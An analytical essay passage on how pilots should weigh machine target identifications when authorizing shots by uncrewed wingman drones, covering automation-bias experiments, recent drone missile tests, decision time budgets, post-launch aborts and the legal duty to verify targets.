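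Software could make one part of the spoken check stricter by blocking weapon release until a named person had answered a request for a declaration, and by treating no answer within a set time as a refusal. In 1994, such a rule would have forced someone on the AWACS to say what the helicopters were, or to admit not knowing. The rule would not show whether the person who answered had checked anything, because a controller could satisfy it by reading "hostile" off the wingman's own track and repeating it.

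## How people weigh an identity supplied by a machine

A controller who repeats the wingman's "hostile" label and a pilot who acts on it have both accepted a machine's conclusion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

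A pilot may wrongly accept a machine's false "hostile", much as the Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a false "missile", or may treat "unknown" as hostile. The pilot can also reject a correct identification, which may mean shooting at a friend or giving an enemy time to shoot first. Telling pilots to distrust the software might stop some from accepting a false "hostile", but it would probably also make them reject more correct identifications.

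### Nine thousand amateurs

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some of the features hidden.

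After most answers, a supposed teammate made a recommendation, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI, and whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the teammate as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

Participants changed 23% of the answers they were allowed to change. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The lower rate in the most experienced group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

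People who misidentified every practice aircraft switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who identified them all correctly. Describing the AI as well tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points on average.

Switching shows that advice influenced participants, but they may have been reasonable to listen to a teammate because their own answers were close to guesses. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 they would get by flipping a coin.

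The participants were not pilots. Horowitz and Kahn argued that this shouldn't matter much, because they saw no reason to expect that people who do such work would perform the task differently. A later study of future officers, which Kahn and Horowitz ran with a West Point researcher, casts doubt on that assumption.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the comparison group.

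The cadets also followed bad advice less often. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's recommendation against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with about 18% for the comparison group. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The researchers found no such difference in algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of all the trials analyzed, and the public in 45%. I doubt this measures distrust very well. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, and there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where a cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

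The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested rather than still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a well-tested adviser is a sensible habit, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other, because the researchers had set correctness at random.

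The cadets saw a picture of the aircraft and answered before the advice appeared, but a pilot authorizing a wingman's shot may have no picture and will often see the machine's label first. The harder rounds, which hid one feature completely, are closer to the pilot's situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of the bias analysis because nobody could check the advice. In the larger study, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. The cadets' 8% may therefore be too optimistic for a pilot at long range.

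### An aid that answers "friend" or "unknown"

The AI in the aircraft experiments named a side, whereas an aid that works like IFF can only confirm a friend.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested such an aid with 12 American military police soldiers on a live-fire range. In each run, ten enemy targets and five friendly ones popped up for three or four seconds, and the two kinds differed only in camouflage pattern. A soldier could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown" in a headset. Tinted goggles let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

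Without an aid, soldiers wearing the darkest goggles shot 68% of the friendly targets. With an aid that recognized every friend, soldiers shot none of the 180 friendly targets across all three light levels. Kogler also tested an aid that recognized only three friends in five. Soldiers using it shot significantly more friendly targets than with the perfect aid when they wore either of the two darker pairs of goggles, but not when they wore the clearest pair. The soldiers said they relied mostly on their eyes in good light and on the aid in poor light.

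Kogler told the soldiers that this aid was 60% reliable. That is the share of friends it recognized, and it doesn't describe how far to trust either answer. "Friend" was always correct. "Unknown" came up for all ten enemies and two friends, so a target that drew this response was an enemy 83% of the time:

| Aid | Friends marked "unknown" | Enemies marked "unknown" | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
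|---|---|---|---|
| None (every target is unknown) | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Recognizes 60% of friends | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Recognizes all friends | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A soldier who couldn't see the camouflage and fired at every "unknown" would have hit two of the five friends. That might look like blind trust in the aid, but the soldier had no better evidence. The mistake would have been to fire in the same way in good light, when a glance at the camouflage could have saved both friends. (Enemies outnumbered friends two to one on this range, so the 83% doesn't carry over to airspace full of friendly aircraft.)

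The targets in the study didn't shoot back. The study also included only 12 soldiers, so the lack of a significant difference in good light doesn't show that the imperfect aid was as safe as the perfect one.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, researchers in Toronto, studied a similar aid for the Canadian defence research agency, in which a rifle-mounted laser queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. Bryant (2009) summarizes their experiments in *Combat Identification (15au)*. To distinguish people who relied too much on the aid from people who were bad at the task, the researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how readily the person shoots. In the standard model of these measures, a person who shoots 90% of enemies and 20% of friends has the same sensitivity as a more cautious person who shoots 80% of enemies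 and 10% of friends.

The best response bias depends on how common friends are and how bad each kind of mistake is. On Kogler's range there was one friend for every two enemies, but only one for every five after the imperfect aid responded "unknown", so a soldier should be somewhat readier to shoot then. The Toronto group could tell whether people relied on the aid too much or too little by comparing their actual bias with the best one.

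Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was, and their reliance on it followed their trust more closely than their beliefs about its accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate. In a follow-up experiment, changing how people activated the aid and how it presented its answers affected their trust but generally not their reliance. Asking pilots whether they trust a wingman therefore can't replace measuring how they use its identifications.

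### When following the machine makes sense

Relying heavily on the software can be rational if it is usually better than the pilot. Suppose it identifies 95% of contacts correctly and the pilot, working alone, identifies 80%, that their errors are independent, and that friends and enemies are equally common. Only the software is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the pilot is right in 4% (0.80 × 0.05). When they disagree, the software is therefore right 19 times out of 23, or about 83% of the time.

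But the pilot can accept that the software is probably right and still refuse the shot. Odds of 19 to 4 are less than 5 to 1, and under the loss table in the earlier NATO example, the odds had to exceed 100 to 1 before a contact was called hostile. If the software labels a contact "hostile" and the pilot's own evidence points to a friend, it will often be sensible to hold fire and get more evidence, if there is time.

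To overrule the software in the right cases, a pilot needs to know what distinguishes them. Suppose the software labels 1,000 contacts hostile and ten of them are friends. Seven of the ten belong to an ally with old transponders, and they are among 37 labeled contacts in that ally's patrol area. Nearly one in five of those 37 is a friend, compared with one in 321 of the rest. A pilot who knows about the ally can question the 37 and catch seven of the ten mistakes. Without that knowledge, the pilot has no reason to doubt those contacts more than any others.

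It therefore helps operators to know specific things, such as which friends might look like enemies, which equipment is faulty and what the software was never built to recognize. The Gettysburg's new operators, for example, didn't know that their IFF was faulty.

Another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes supports this emphasis on friends. Participants in a simulated patrol had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They tended to shoot more friends when a friend might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. Uncertainty about the enemy's features made them miss more enemies but didn't lead them to shoot more friends. In a separate experiment, 28 Canadian reservists mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies after reading that there was a general threat in the area. A briefing that covers only the enemy could plausibly make people more likely to mistake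 friends and neutrals for enemies.

### Battle managers and real stakes

Since April 2025, the US Air Force's DASH experiments have paired AI tools with air battle managers, who direct fighters from radar aircraft and ground stations. Their work is closer to the wingman problem. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reported that machine support led to faster and better decisions in the first experiment.

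In the second experiment, the AI produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* (BABL AI, 2025) explains that the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. That choice comes after someone has decided that the target is an enemy, so a battle manager could become very good at comparing the options without ever questioning the identity they all depend on.

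The AI is fast, but its output still needs checking. The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* refers to hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. Checking 30 options at five seconds each would take a battle manager two and a half minutes, far longer than the AI took to produce them. To judge how well battle managers handle a machine's identifications, the Air Force would need to plant some wrong ones and count how many the managers caught.

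No lives depended on the answers in any of these experiments, and researchers disagree about how high stakes affect people's reliance on automation. Horowitz and Kahn cite work suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Pearson et al. (2016) discuss an experiment in which people relied more on automation in riskier scenarios, but it had only 40 participants, and Pearson et al. question whether its human adviser gave consistent recommendations. Neither result justifies assuming that a pilot will check more carefully when the weapon is real.

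### Displaying the machine's confidence

People respond to a machine's displayed confidence, but displaying it helps only if it is accurate. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports a target-detection experiment in which 41 participants worked with an imperfect aid. The experiment varied whether the aid was an expert or a novice and whether its stated confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%. People were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. The West Point cadets responded in much the same way to a description that had no connection to accuracy.

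The best evidence for displaying an aid's reliability comes from a third experiment in Toronto, where participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic dimmed and broke up as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together instead of in separate places. This suggests that a fighter's display should show the strength of the evidence in the hostile symbol itself, as long as the symbol stays easy to see.

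A more recent experiment was less encouraging. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) analyzed data from 29 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of both walked toward each soldier from 50 or 75 meters away. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots showed the software's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, which became more accurate as the figure approached.

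The displays did little to change the overall number of errors, but they seem to have removed a useful caution about calling distant figures enemies. When the camouflage was clear and the screen showed no estimate, soldiers who called a distant figure an enemy were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 38% when they called one a friend. They evidently wanted better evidence before calling someone an enemy. With the dots, the two rates were 33% and 37%. These error rates are imprecise, so the rise from 18% to 33% is suggestive at best. For nearby figures, the soldiers kept their caution with or without the display.

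Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the display more when they couldn't see well, which fits what Kogler's soldiers reported. The timing may have made this worse, because the soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, often using the software's estimate before it had become reliable.

The Toronto participants learned how often the aid was right overall, while these soldiers had only a few seconds to interpret a changing estimate for one target. A pilot deciding whether to authorize a shot would probably do better if the symbol came with a tested error rate for that kind of contact instead of a percentage that keeps changing. Software that can assess its own reliability might eventually provide a better guide. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues are working toward such software for maritime surveillance, and have so far collected baseline results from 35 people on a simulated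 task.

### Second looks and named sources

A rule could require the pilot to look again before authorizing a shot. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people evaluate the output critically and verify it independently. Independence matters because a second look didn't stop Patriot units from shooting down the F/A-18C in 2003.

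In the aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. When a pilot has independent evidence, a fighter's display could similarly show the radar track and flight schedule, ask the pilot to identify the contact, and only then reveal the wingman's label. We don't know whether this would reduce wrong authorizations, since neither aircraft study included a group that saw the label first. Asking first would also take time, and it would be pointless when the pilot has only the evidence the wingman sent.

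Another person can give an independent opinion, but people may not use it well. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice on an X-ray screening task from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants made too little use of both. A pilot with a controller on the radio and a label on the screen could likewise ignore the better source.

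Naming the sources behind a label, such as "no IFF reply" and "engine match", has less direct support because none of these experiments tested it. The argument for it is that a pilot who knows about an ally's old transponders can apply that knowledge to "no IFF reply", but not to "hostile, 97%". The main argument against it also comes from Romeo and Conti's review. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If designers name sources, they should group them by origin, as suggested earlier for fused tracks, and test whether pilots catch more wrong labels.

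### Practice with wrong identifications

Very accurate software gives pilots little chance to learn what its mistakes look like. If one hostile label in a thousand is wrong, a pilot who handles 200 hostile labels has an 82% chance of seeing no wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Instructors can plant wrong identifications in a simulator, which lets pilots see mistakes without making the real software less accurate.

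If instructors plant errors in one label in ten during training, pilots may stay that suspicious in combat and reject many correct identifications. Instructors could tell pilots the software's real error rate and give each planted error a realistic cause, such as a track swap or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. Pilots would then practice recognizing the circumstances in which the software fails, which is more useful than learning to doubt it in general.

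The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but they don't establish that it does. Cadets learn about AI and making decisions in war, and they followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But the academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. A convincing test would assign pilots at random to practice with or without planted errors, then measure how often each group accepted a wrong "hostile", fired on an "unknown" that was a friend, and rejected a correct identification. If a course improved only the first measure, it might just have taught pilots to reject identifications more often, whether or not they were correct.

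## Authorizing the wingman's shot

A pilot who has practiced spotting a wrong "hostile" gets only a few chances to use that skill during a wingman's attack. The attack normally runs in this order:

1. Someone assigns the wingman a target, usually by sending it a track.
2. The wingman flies to a place from which its missile can reach the target. It may then send a request to fire.
3. A person authorizes the attack.
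4. The wingman launches the missile.
5. The missile steers toward the target's predicted position with the help of radio corrections, then switches on its own radar.
6. If someone discovers a mistake, that person tries to withdraw the permission or stop the missile.

Several public tests since late 2025 have covered assignment, authorization and launch. Accounts of these tests include little about guidance or stopping a shot.

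### Australia's shot at a target drone

The most detailed account is of the Ghost Bat's shot on December 8, 2025. It took place during Trial Kareela 25-4, a nearly four-week test campaign at Woomera, South Australia, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

The three aircraft took off from separate places. Boeing reported that once the Ghost Bat was in the air, an operator aboard the E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft took "custodianship" of it, which covered safety and oversight of the engagement. An F/A-18F Super Hornet flew in formation with the drone and identified the target for the whole team. The Ghost Bat changed its position before the E-7A authorized the shot.

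Boeing doesn't state the role of the person who authorized the shot. The most likely candidate is the operator who had custody of the drone, but that operator may have been relaying a more senior person's decision. Anyone investigating a mistaken shot would need to know who made the decision, because the person with engagement authority might never have looked at the track.

The drone flew itself, adjusted its position and launched the weapon. The Aviationist describes it as a release platform that relied on the other two aircraft for sensor and guidance data. Some Ghost Bats carry an infrared sensor, but Boeing credits the identification to the Super Hornet alone, so the drone apparently provided no evidence about whose aircraft the target was. Boeing's phrase "autonomous weapon engagement" therefore seems to refer to the flying and the firing.

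This arrangement helped the operator authorizing the shot, because a human crew flew beside the drone with the target on its own sensors, and the operator could presumably have asked that crew to look again. But the Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the Ghost Bat as a wingman to the Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. If the drone flew ahead of a Wedgetail with no fighter alongside, the operator would have only the Wedgetail's radar and whatever the drone could detect.

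### American shots at simulated targets

Anduril's Fury went through similar steps in July 2026. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said the company's Lattice software took in a target track and the drone fired after an operator ordered it to attack, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). But the target existed only as data, and whoever wrote the scenario had already decided whose aircraft it was.

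Breaking Defense called the missile live, while an Air Force spokesperson called it inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Both descriptions can be right if the missile had a working motor but no explosive warhead, which is common in tests.

Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that "it was tracking the target" but declined to give details. Since there was no aircraft to reflect a radar signal, the missile or the drone must have been following supplied data or a simulated echo. That is a useful test of the connection between the missile and the drone, but it also means that a missile flying accurately toward a track is no evidence that the track is right.

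*YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that General Atomics' Vengeance fired at another digital target in November, over the China Lake range in California. In earlier flights with inert missiles, the Air Force had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link to the weapon and whether it carried out operator commands precisely. That precision is essential, but it also means the aircraft will carry out a mistaken order. Rogoway doesn't report who gave the order to fire or where the track came from.

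The operator in such a test can be on the ground instead of piloting a nearby fighter. In an earlier Vengeance flight, a person on the ground sent commands directly to the aircraft, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

A fighter pilot did take control of a Fury in October. The pilot of an F-22 gave "high-level tactical directives" to one drone, and its software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, D'Urso reports. In a separate demonstration with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, an F-22 sent commands that included "airborne threat engagement tasks", according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. Together the tests cover much of the planned mission, but in separate pieces:

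| Test | Target | Who gave the orders | What the wingman did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat, December 2025 | A target drone in flight | Someone aboard a radar aircraft | Moved into position and fired |
| Fury, July 2026 | Simulated | An operator | Took in a track and fired |
| Fury, October 2026 | Simulated combat tasks | An F-22 pilot | Maneuvered and carried out the tasks |
| Vengeance, November 2026 | Simulated | An operator | Fired from its internal bay |

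In the July shot, as Shushnar describes it, a person picked the target and ordered the drone to attack it. With a request, the wingman's software picks a contact and prompts the pilot for permission to attack. The pilot then starts from the software's choice, which may encourage automation bias. A person giving an order may rely on the same wrong label, but has to choose that contact over others. A successful test of orders is therefore only limited evidence of how well pilots will handle requests.

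### Targets whose identity everyone knew

None of these tests, as the air forces and companies have described them, required anyone to identify an ambiguous aircraft. In Australia, staff of the company Qinetiq launched the target from the ground. The American crews fired at targets that a computer had created. Turkey's Kizilelma drone also fired at a target drone in late 2025. (Trevithick dates that shot to December, The Aviationist to late November.)

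Engineers have good reasons to begin with a target of known identity. If the missile misses, they have fewer possible causes to investigate. Nobody responsible for a test range would want a real missile in the air while a crew was unsure which contact was the target. Air forces may well have tested identification in simulators or in secret.

Testers can check identification without firing a missile. Several aircraft could approach a wingman, including a friend with its transponder off, a neutral aircraft and a stand-in for an enemy. The pilot would get requests to fire, and a computer would record each authorization as a simulated launch. Digital targets would make the test even easier to run, since a programmer can make a simulated friend's transponder fail or swap two tracks just before the request.

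The useful results would be the share of friendly aircraft that pilots authorized an attack on, and the share of enemy aircraft that they refused to authorize an attack on or authorized too late. Measuring these shares takes many trials. If pilots made no mistakes in 30 trials with friendly aircraft, the true error rate could still be about 10%. As a rule of thumb, no errors in *n* trials means the rate is probably below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

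That many real flights would be impractical, but they could be simulated. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December that he wanted to go through trial and error in virtual space before risking people. He was speaking about experiments in general, but the same simulators could include the planted errors suggested earlier for training.

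### Two statements from the Air Force

The U.S. Air Force said in its announcement of the July shot both that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator" and that the aircraft can run the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The statements are consistent if the pilot first authorizes an attack on one track, and the aircraft then turns toward it, prepares the missile and fires at the moment it calculates is best. The parameters might be a maximum range, a time limit or an area. In Anduril's account of the July test, an operator tasked the aircraft with a particular target, which fits this reading.

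The announcement could also be read more loosely, so that a pilot could define an area and a kind of target, and the aircraft could attack whatever met the description. A human would arguably still have decided to release the weapons, since the pilot set the conditions, but that pilot might never have seen the aircraft that the missile hit. The announcement doesn't define the parameters, and "exclusively with a human operator" doesn't specify whether the decision has to be about one particular aircraft.

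The announcement also says that the operator keeps command and control of the drone "at all times". Taken literally, this would forbid a shot after the radio link fails. The restriction matters because commanders are most tempted to give permission in advance when they expect jamming. What the software does when the link drops will show whether the Air Force means the phrase literally.

An assessor could learn more by asking whether the wingman needs new permission in four specific cases than by reading the general statements. The cases are when its first missile misses, when the target turns back, when the track breaks and reappears under a new number, and when the link fails between permission and launch. If the wingman had to ask again in all four, the pilot would be authorizing something close to a single shot. In any case where it doesn't have to ask, the software makes a decision that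 the pilot might assume a human still makes.

### One shot, one target or any target that fits

Permission can cover a single missile, a single target or a whole class of targets. The pilot needs to know more as the permission gets wider:

| The pilot authorizes | The software still decides | The pilot needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | The exact moment of launch | Whose aircraft it is, and what else is flying near it |
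| One target | When and from where to fire, and how many missiles to use | All of that, plus what will cancel the permission |
| Any target that meets set conditions | Which aircraft to attack | How often a friend or an airliner would meet the conditions, and who will fly through the area |

When the pilot authorizes a single shot, the evidence has to stay valid for only a few seconds. The pilot needs to know how the target was identified and whether the track has been unbroken since then. The pilot also needs to know about nearby aircraft, because the missile's radar may pick up one of them instead. If the missile misses, the wingman has to ask again, so the pilot can check the evidence again before another shot.

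When the pilot authorizes one target, the wingman can wait for a better position. If it launches 50 seconds after getting permission, a target flying at 300 meters per second will have moved 15 kilometers. By then, a track swap may have transferred the permission to a different aircraft, or the target may have crossed a border that the rules of engagement protect. The pilot needs to know which changes will cancel the permission automatically and which ones to watch for. A time limit on the permission is a crude but useful safeguard because it covers changes that the programmers didn't anticipate.

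When the pilot authorizes **any target that meets set conditions**, nobody reviews the individual aircraft before the wingman fires. Authorization works this way in the closed strips of airspace described earlier, where a missile battery may treat anything that enters as hostile. According to Hawley, it also worked this way in the Patriot batteries of April 2003, where an order to ready the launchers was enough for one of them to fire automatically.

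The pilot can still reduce the danger by choosing the area and time well. Suppose *n* friendly aircraft pass through the area while the permission is in force, and the software wrongly matches a fraction *p* of them to the conditions. The expected number of attacks on friends is then *np*. With invented figures, if *p* is one in a thousand and 40 friends pass through, the expected number is 0.04, or an average of one every 25 missions. Moving the area away from the friends' return route might cut *n* from 40 to two and the expected number to 0.002. A pilot reviewing each shot would have to catch 19 errors in 20 to achieve the same reduction.

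This calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, but it may not. The two friends that still enter the area are off their planned route, perhaps because of damage that also disabled their transponders. If the software misidentifies such aircraft one time in 20, the expected number of attacks on them is 0.1 per mission, or one in every ten missions. Moving the area would have protected the aircraft that were already fairly safe but not the two most at risk.

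A pilot can also be confident that an area is clear and be wrong because the schedule is wrong. In 1994, the F-15 pilots expected no friendly helicopters in the no-fly zone because the schedule gave no times for the Black Hawks. With a permission based on conditions, that omission would have led directly to an attack, without even the brief look that the pilots took.

Wide permission to fire is easier to justify for cruise missiles than for aircraft, at least where no friendly aircraft flies in the same way. Cruise missiles carry no one, and they may arrive too quickly for a separate decision on each. But the Patriot crew of 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew both thought they were shooting at a missile. An order to attack only missiles doesn't protect an aircraft that the software has classified as a missile.

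### Sixty-seven seconds

The time available for a decision depends on distance and closing speed. Suppose a wingman sends a request when a target is 80 kilometers away, and the pilot has to decide before it is 40 kilometers away. (Both distances are invented. The 40 kilometers might be the point where waiting longer would let the enemy shoot first.) If both aircraft fly at 300 meters per second straight toward each other, the distance shrinks by 600 meters every second:

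(80,000 − 40,000) / 600 ≈ 67 seconds.

If three requests arrive together, the pilot has 22 seconds for each.

Suppose the pilot needs four seconds to notice and read a request, five to compare it with the fighter's own display and the flight schedule, and two to answer. Asking a controller adds 15 seconds, so a full check takes 26. The pilot has time to fully check two requests but not three, which would take 78 seconds. Checking three without asking the controller would take 33 seconds, so the pilot would be most likely to skip that step, which is the only one that might bring in evidence from outside the team.

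Pilots would probably spend less time on the requests that look clear. If two look clear and get 11 seconds each, the third can have 45 seconds, which is ample for a full check. This is sensible if the contact that looks doubtful is the one most likely to be misidentified. But a contact looks clear because the software gives its label high confidence, so a friendly aircraft mislabeled with high confidence would get only 11 seconds.

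Designers have a few ways to find more time:

- **Ask earlier.** The wingman could send its requests at 87 kilometers, which would leave enough time for all three checks. It would need good enough evidence at that distance, and the pilot would have to watch for changes afterward.
- **Close more slowly.** If the wingman flew 50 degrees to one side of the target's direction, the two aircraft would close at about 490 meters per second, which gives the pilot 81 seconds. Many fighter radars can still see a target at that angle.
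- **Share the work.** A second crew member or a controller could take one of the requests, as long as everyone knows who has which.

A wingman can also wait past the decision point, since it has no crew to lose if the enemy shoots first. If the pilot hasn't answered by then, the software should treat that as a refusal, at least when no crewed aircraft is in danger. If the software treats silence as permission, the wingman will fire when an overloaded pilot is too busy to refuse.

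The budget is also optimistic because it assumes the pilot has nothing else to do and leaves out the age of the data. If a relayed track is 12 seconds old when the request appears, some of the evidence is already out of date.

Adding drones makes the problem worse. Trevithick reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight wingmen per fighter. Eight simultaneous requests would leave the pilot eight seconds for each, less than the 11 seconds needed without a controller. Requests wouldn't often arrive all at once, but they would be most likely to during a mass attack.

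Cropsey warned that operators already face a "massive cognitive load". He wants the choice of what to shoot to become "largely intuitive", and compared the ideal to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. A simpler display would help a pilot who has 22 seconds. But the simplest display, a red symbol and a button, would leave out everything that might justify a refusal. A better one might show the most serious reason for doubt beside the button, such as "all evidence from one sensor", which a pilot could read in a second or two.

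### Correcting a mistake after launch

Until the wingman launches, the pilot can cancel the attack completely, provided the message arrives in time. After launch, the options quickly get worse.

Suppose the missile leaves at 40 kilometers and averages 900 meters per second toward a target that is approaching at 300. They meet after about 33 seconds. If the missile's own radar takes over for the last 12 kilometers, that phase lasts ten seconds, which leaves 23 seconds in which the missile relies on radio corrections. (These are also invented figures, and a real missile's speed changes throughout its flight.)

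During those 23 seconds, the launching aircraft can correct errors in the target's position. If the target turns, an updated track moves the predicted meeting point. A mistaken identification is harder to correct, because ending the updates doesn't stop a missile of this kind. It normally flies on to the last predicted position, switches on its radar and looks for a target there. In principle, the wingman could send the missile a position in empty sky so that it finds nothing, but that requires software that offers the option, a working link, and enough knowledge of the traffic to choose sky that is empty.

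Some weapons can also destroy themselves in flight. The interceptor in the 2017 missile-defense test did so after a sailor mistakenly labeled its target friendly. Missiles on test ranges often carry a special device for this, so even if an operator ended a shot during a test, that wouldn't prove the wartime missile had the same feature. It isn't clear from the published accounts of the wingman tests whether the person who authorized the shot could have stopped it afterward.

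Even with a working abort command, the pilot has little time to use it. Suppose a friendly crew recognizes its own position in the radio call and objects ten seconds after launch. The pilot takes five seconds to understand the objection and press a button, and the links to the wingman and the missile take two more. That leaves six of the 23 seconds for the missile to turn away. If the objection comes seven seconds later, the missile's own radar has probably taken over by the time the command arrives. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the strike group's staff went almost five minutes without ordering a cease-fire, about nine times as long as this missile's flight.

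Stopping a shot should be easier than authorizing one. Anyone could be allowed to stop it with a single word on a common frequency, without first establishing who is right. A mistaken "stop" usually wastes a missile and may let an enemy escape, while ignoring a correct one can kill a friendly crew. Letting an enemy escape is still serious if it is about to fire on a crewed aircraft.

Once the missile is using its own radar, the only option left may be to warn the people in the target aircraft. They might turn away or eject, as the first Super Hornet's crew did. The warning has to be on a frequency they are listening to, and the Black Hawk crews of 1994 received no such warning. At long range they may not see the missile, because its motor can burn out well before it arrives.

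The pilot can do much more about the next missile. If the permission covered the target rather than a single shot, the wingman might automatically fire again when the first missile misses, so an objection has to cancel the whole permission as well as the shot in flight. If the wingman misidentified the target because of a wrong entry in a shared library, other drones may be requesting permission to fire at more friendly aircraft because of the same error, and the pilot can still refuse those requests.

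## Deciding whether an authorization was a judgment

A pilot who refuses a wingman's next request because the last one went wrong is clearly exercising judgment. Most authorizations leave an investigator less evidence, perhaps only a recorded symbol and the word "yes". Law and military policy set requirements for whoever authorizes the shot, but a person can meet most of them without knowing much about whose aircraft the target is.

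### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is a military objective, as Queguiner explains in a review of the precautions attackers must take. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

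Article 49(3) confines this part of the treaty, including this rule, to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and to attacks from the air on targets on land. The rule covers a missile fired at a fighter over a city, because the wreckage could land on people, but mostly doesn't cover one fired over the open sea, even if the target turns out to be an airliner. A separate paragraph of Article 57 covers that case, but it requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

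A more useful text for air combat is the manual on air and missile warfare that a Harvard University program published in 2009. It restates the law as a group of experts understood it, and is not a treaty. Under the manual, a crew must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it, using the best means available and allowing for how immediate the threat is. Relevant evidence includes a visual check, answers to radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, IFF codes, flight path and information from air traffic control. The duty to take precautions also covers uncrewed combat aircraft.

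An uncrewed wingman may raise the standard for checking a target, because sending it in for a closer look is more feasible with nobody aboard. A pilot who could have done this and didn't might struggle to argue that the check was as thorough as circumstances allowed.

The United States and Turkey have both fired missiles from uncrewed jets, and neither is a party to the protocol. Many lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. But according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told UN negotiators in September 2026 that accepting similar wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled custom.

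The law doesn't set a number for how sure an attacker must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects the common idea of a single threshold of certainty, arguing that it doesn't reflect how militaries choose targets. Commanders who prepare different loss tables for peace and war are also varying the certainty they require, so an assessor can't simply compare a wingman's odds with a legal minimum.

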